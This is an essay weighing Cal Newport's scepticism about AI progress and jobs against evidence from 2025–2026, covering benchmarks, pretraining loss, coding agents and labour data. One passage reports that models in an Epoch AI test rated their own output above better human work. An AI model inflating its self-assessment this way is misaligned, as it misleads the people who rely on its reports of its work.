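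Greenblatt (2025) gave a more balanced assessment in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published the same month as Newport's essay. Progress had sped up somewhat, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was possible, and noted that several training runs much larger than GPT-4's had not produced "any very large jumps". Newport was right that there had been no leap, but this evidence suggests he was wrong that progress had slowed.

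### Progress since the essay

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the low end is more than twice the horizon of GPT-5, which was released six months earlier. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative. METR now warns that its original tasks cannot give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They warned that the models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

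The change is just as clear on other tests. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model OpenAI released alongside GPT-5, ranked fifth of the 136 models that Epoch AI was tracking at the time. It now ranks 91st of 242, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini*. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples, GPT-5 mini scored 4%, and the best score is now 96%. Scores on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, rose by a similar amount between March and November 2026. Whatever the cause, AI has improved a lot since August 2025.

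Newport's doubts about benchmarks have held up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while real work is messier. The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

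These problems affect the estimated length of the time horizon more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although one kind of systematic error could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

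Cost is another problem, and Ord's work on it also supports Newport's caution. He has argued that the cost of using AI agents is rising exponentially as they take on longer tasks, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. At those prices, a model that can do a task is not always worth using for it.

### How much tuning can add

One way to test Newport's car analogy is to compare models with the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives a score of 149 for o3, which had roughly the same loss.

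Epoch AI publishes a similar index, on which o1 scores 142.7. The top score on that index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the two scales are comparable, as o1's scores suggest, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals more than three years of progress at the slower rate. OpenAI released the two models 11 months apart, so the improvement was much greater than Newport's comparison to a tuned Camry suggests.

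Pre-training still matters. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pre-training loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the most capable of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). So roughly half of the progress came from better pre-training, and the rest came mainly from post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate also applies to the leading companies' closed models.

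Post-training can also be narrow, as Newport suspected. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in several measures of capability and found none in the one based on a test called WeirdML. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions.

### The loss record

Newport's central claim was about pre-training, and outsiders had little direct evidence on it for more than a year after his essay. That changed on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the pre-training loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that the company had kept out of training. Pachocki described most other AI methods as ways of "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pre-training,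 so on this point he is closer to Newport than many of Newport's critics are.

According to The Rupture Brief, loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when the models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step.

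The fall was very uneven. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. This is the slowdown in pre-training that Newport identified without access to these figures.

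His explanation for it is less convincing. He wrote that the scaling laws "worked until they didn't", but these laws relate loss to computation, so they fail only if a company adds computation and the loss does not fall as predicted. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to scale up its pre-training, then solved its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research and used computing power that had built up in the meantime. GPT-4.5 fits this account, although its disappointing results had alarmed the industry. It was the one much larger model of the period, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss is similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later.

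OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, so it can't settle the question. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the chart as evidence that pre-training has not reached a plateau, but would like to see loss plotted against training computation. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the scaling law predicts that loss will fall by the same percentage every year, which is a slightly smaller amount each time. A sevenfold acceleration must therefore come from faster growth in computation, better methods, or an error in measurement.

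Ord suspects an error. Mowshowitz doubts there is one but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the company also changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make progress in the slow years look slower than it was. The sudden speed-up also doesn't appear in indexes of capability. METR researchers have suggested, as a hypothesis, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

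Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and later co-founded Anthropic, published figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) showing that the loss of the company's models has also fallen over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but says it leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only loss would therefore have missed much of the progress that followed GPT-4, as would someone looking only at model size in 2025.

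### Superintelligence

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof and before OpenAI published its loss record, Newport restated his position in stronger terms. He wrote that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, "many, many key technical innovations" are still missing. He dismissed the companies' expectation that their models will design better versions of themselves as an idea futurists have promoted since the 1960s. But he does think pursuing superintelligence is harmful, and cited that summer's attacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, which he blamed on reckless OpenAI experiments with agents.

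The fall in loss is consistent with this. It is evidence that larger and better training runs still improve prediction, but it leaves open how far such improvement can go. According to Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, OpenAI's Altman acknowledged at least one missing ability at the GPT-5 press briefing when he said that AGI would arrive once AI systems could learn continuously. Newport had pointed to the same gap in 2023, when he stressed that a model's parameters stay fixed after training.

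Newport's dismissal of self-improvement is harder to defend, because there is now some evidence to debate. METR reported in November that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, perhaps because it adopted the same methods later. On that reading, each company has sped up once, and there is no sign yet of a speed-up that causes further ones.

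Some readers share Newport's view of language models but reject the conclusion he draws from it. In a comment on *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, a safety researcher agreed that language models are not on the path to superintelligence and that it will not arrive within five years, but "strenuously" disagreed that this was a reason to stop discussing it. Another commenter argued that the discussion should continue because researchers will look for another method if language models can't reach superintelligence.

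## Has AI changed work as its makers predicted?

AI has improved quickly since August 2025, but its effect on employment has so far been small, much as Newport expected. He based this expectation partly on what the models couldn't do, and that reasoning has held up badly. His reasoning about what jobs consist of has held up better.

### The forecasts up to 2025

In 2023 Newport thought that ChatGPT "in its current form" was unlikely to disrupt the job market much. He pointed out that a lot of office work isn't writing, and that the writing people do at work often depends on knowing their field and their colleagues. His example was an email about a confusing point in his university's hiring process, which had to go to the right person in the dean's office. Nothing in ChatGPT's training could have helped. He also expected employers to hesitate to use a program that made things up.

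His blog post that day, *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, said more bluntly that the program was "almost certainly not going to take your job". The first commenter replied that a company had just dismissed its four-person marketing department because its chief executive could now produce the copy with ChatGPT. Another asked why an employer couldn't train the program on its own internal writing. That was a good objection, and employers didn't even need to retrain the model. They can include their files and old emails in its input, so gaps in its training matter less than Newport assumed.

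For the October 2024 essay, Newport watched students use ChatGPT on real assignments. He recounts in *The Perfect Cheating Machine?* that a graduate student he calls Chris rarely kept the chatbot's text and didn't seem to work any faster. Newport describes the program as a sounding board that "couldn't produce large sections of usable text", in a passage reproduced in Conffab's *What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT?* (2024). He concluded that students were trying to reduce the most intense moments of effort, even if the whole job took longer.

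Newport later found some support in an MIT Media Lab experiment, which he discusses in *Is AI Making Us Lazy?* People who wrote essays unaided showed stronger connectivity in one band of brain activity than people who relied on ChatGPT. But students who handed over the whole essay would presumably also show weaker connectivity, so the experiment doesn't show whether most students do that. A professor with 28 years at a regional university commented that many students there used AI for "EVERYTHING", including emails. Newport's subjects had let a journalist watch them work, and students who hand over whole assignments are unlikely to volunteer for that.

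By August 2025 Newport had a more specific forecast. If the sceptics he quoted were right, programming and academia would change dramatically and a few occupations, such as voice acting and social-media copywriting, might almost disappear, but AI might not cause mass disruption in the job market. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted AI might wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

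### The agents that did not arrive

Newport's December 2025 essay *Why A.I. Didn’t Transform Our Lives in 2025* opens with Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, had promised that ChatGPT would fill out online forms and book restaurants. Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had predicted a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

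The AI makers' optimism came from programming. In a May 2025 demonstration, OpenAI's coding agent Codex added a page about tacos to a user's website. It looked through the files, found where the new line belonged and wrote it, more or less as Newport would have done.

Newport's first explanation for why this skill didn't carry over is that agents struggle to use a mouse. Programmers can do most of their work by typing a limited set of commands into a text terminal, and language models handle text best, as Alex Shaw, co-creator of the coding test Terminal-Bench, told him. Most other office work involves pointing and clicking. ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, once spent nearly fifteen minutes trying to select a price from a drop-down menu on a real-estate site. Start-ups were building replicas of popular websites to study how people use a cursor. Other developers wanted agents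 to bypass the screen, for example with the Model Context Protocol, which lets agents operate software through text requests.

The underlying models' mistakes are the other part of the explanation. OpenAI's launch video included a map for visiting every major-league baseball stadium, with a stop in the Gulf of Mexico. Marcus told Newport that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". When Newport asked ChatGPT how it would book a hotel, it listed eighteen steps and sub-steps. If an agent got each one right 90% of the time and never noticed an error, it would complete all eighteen correctly 15% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 83% of the time.

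One sub-step ranked rooms by adding weighted scores for location, rating and loyalty benefits and subtracting a weighted penalty for price. ChatGPT didn't specify the weights. The invented scores below, which leave out loyalty, show why the missing weights worried Newport.

| Hotel | Location | Rating | Price penalty | Total, equal weights | Total, price counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
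| Comfortable | 8 | 9 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| Seedy | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 7 |

Newport ended by quoting Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had said in October that this was really the "Decade of the Agent".

### Had agents already joined?

In the follow-up post, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport called for judging AI by its "real, present capabilities". Programmers discussing the post on the forum Hacker News in January 2026 thought he had overlooked some. One described the coding agent Claude Code as "basically a full-time 'employee'", though still a tool. Another had given five tasks to Codex, also a coding agent, in December and said it "just did them". Commenters also corrected Newport's dates. He had placed Claude Code and Codex in "previous years", but both came out in 2025, the year he called a failure.

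In the thread's most useful comment, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that agents that could take over a human employee's tasks hadn't appeared in 2025, but agents that could do whatever a person does by typing commands "absolutely did". Altman's words cover both kinds, and Newport was right that the first hadn't appeared. Others in the thread improved on Newport's explanation by pointing out that an agent can use compilers and tests to find out quickly and exactly what is wrong with code, but has nothing comparable for a slide deck.

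The essay's timing was also unlucky. Karpathy gave his verdict in October 2025. *November Inflection*, on the developer Martin Fowler's website, dates the turning point for coding agents to the following month, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5.

The drop-down menu is no longer a good example either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms and customer records among the tasks its September 2026 model can handle. Agents can now use a mouse, but they are slow and fail often. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations.

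### Small tools for small businesses

By June 2026 some AI leaders had softened their forecasts. Newport notes in his post on that month's essay that Altman was "delighted" to have been wrong about a jobs apocalypse, and that Amodei now expected AI to replace large parts of jobs rather than whole ones.

In *Instead of Taking Your Job, A.I. Might Transform It*, Newport compares AI to his high school summer job writing rough web programs for a management consulting firm, including one for timesheets and another for tracking the IT department's inventory. The small-business owners he interviewed were using coding agents in much the same way, to build quick tools for annoying problems. He also reports on a new strategy called "freestyle work". None of this looked to him like "the digital equivalent of a power loom".

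This is useful reporting on how people use AI, but weak evidence about employment. Newport spoke to several owners, all already heavy users of AI. One of his cases also points the other way. A tool took over about 80% of the work of matching payments, equal to the work of 3.2 of the four people who did it, and freed three of them, as one would expect if the task were automated. Whether anyone loses their job depends on whether the business has other work for them.

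The programs Newport wrote in his summer job put no consultants out of work, but a firm with a coding agent would have had less reason to hire him as a teenager. A reader of the post raised this concern, asking whether new programmers' skills still had value.

### More code, and what becomes of it

The August 2025 essay forecast dramatic change in programming, the field with the best data. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer completed. Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 over ten months. By then, AI was writing about 90% of them. The agents Altman predicted had materially changed this company's output, a few months later than he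 forecast.

It is less certain how much of the doubling AI caused. When He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of 46%, but stricter methods gave smaller and statistically weaker estimates. The added changes were larger than before, which is evidence that developers had not split up their work to hit the target. Engineers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes. But each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. The company put no limit on AI spending, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound. They did not measure what the extra code was worth.

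Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) came closer to measuring that in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which used data on more than 100,000 developers. Autonomous coding agents brought the total rise in coding activity to 180%. But developers started only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan, and app downloads did not rise to match.

Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula with that elasticity, if coding *c* and the remaining human work *h* count equally and both start at 1, then

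output = (½*c*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If coding rises by 180%, *c* is 2.8 and output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise output by only 26%, because somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and persuade people to use it. The equal weights are illustrative, but the result is close to the 30% rise in releases.

Newport suspects that AI speeds up the wrong parts of other jobs as well. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, he cites ActivTrak's data on 164,000 workers. After they started using AI, they spent more than twice as much time on email and messaging and 9% less on focused work. As one reader pointed out, ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees. The figures also measure activity, not results. Another reader, a developer, reported doing less deep work because tasks that once took a week now took an hour.

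Epoch AI tested the quality of the work directly in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), using tasks from its own operations. None of six recent models met the standard it expects of employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, a serious fault if they are supposed to check themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are nearly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The results come from one demanding employer, but they support Newport's view that a benchmark score is weak evidence of whether a model can do a job.

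### The size of the market

The sceptics' forecast of the generative AI market was too low. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, told Newport in August 2025 that generative AI was "a fifty-billion-dollar market, not a trillion-dollar market". Marcus agreed, but said it might reach a hundred billion. The writer Benjamin Todd calculates in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached a combined $100 billion in annualized revenue by July 2026.

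Companies usually calculate annualized revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, which overstates the past year's sales if they have been growing. A company whose monthly sales climb steadily from $1 billion to $5 billion over a year ends with annualized revenue of $60 billion, but sold only about $36 billion that year. Growth can also stop. Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier.

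Even so, at July's pace the two companies would take in about $42 billion between August and December, so their 2026 sales should pass Zitron's figure even without the rest of the industry. It's too early to say the same of Marcus's $100 billion. Zitron's complaint about costs is separate from his forecast. He had calculated that the largest technology companies spent $560 billion on AI in eighteen months and earned about $35 billion from it, and higher revenue doesn't by itself make that spending profitable.

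### Why employment has held up

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Welcome to the new zero’*, explains that the labour force shrank by 178,000, so fewer people were looking for work. As the population aged and immigration declined, the number of new jobs needed each month to hold unemployment steady fell from about 250,000 in 2023 to around zero in late 2025.

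There is little sign of AI in these numbers. The largest loss listed in Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where language models can do little of the work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to interest rates and inflation. Ingram cites an analysis that found lower unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI.

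*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off more than a million people a month. The count depends on what companies choose to tell the public, and some may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway because that sounds better to investors. It also leaves out companies that only stop hiring beginners. There is some reason to worry about those beginners, because 28% of unemployed Americans have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI spending is currently adding jobs as well.

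None of this shows that the models have stalled. US unemployment is about where it was in January 2025, before Claude Code existed, and since then AI has gone from struggling with menus to proving the Riemann hypothesis under a mathematician's guidance. Employment can stay level despite such progress because a job combines many tasks, and automating some makes the rest the bottleneck. Companies also need time to reorganize, as the ten months at an unusually willing software company show. And a shrinking labour force hides weak demand for workers. The economist David Autor argued in a February 2024 essay that rich countries would "run out of workers before we run out of jobs".

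The same reasoning makes stable employment a poor guide to the next few years. In the formula above, making AI better at coding alone adds almost nothing more to output. But if AI also took over the checking and deciding, the limit would disappear and the need for people could fall quickly. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, predicted in February 2026 that AI would reach human-level performance on most professional tasks within twelve to eighteen months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Amodei's original five-year forecast runs until 2030.
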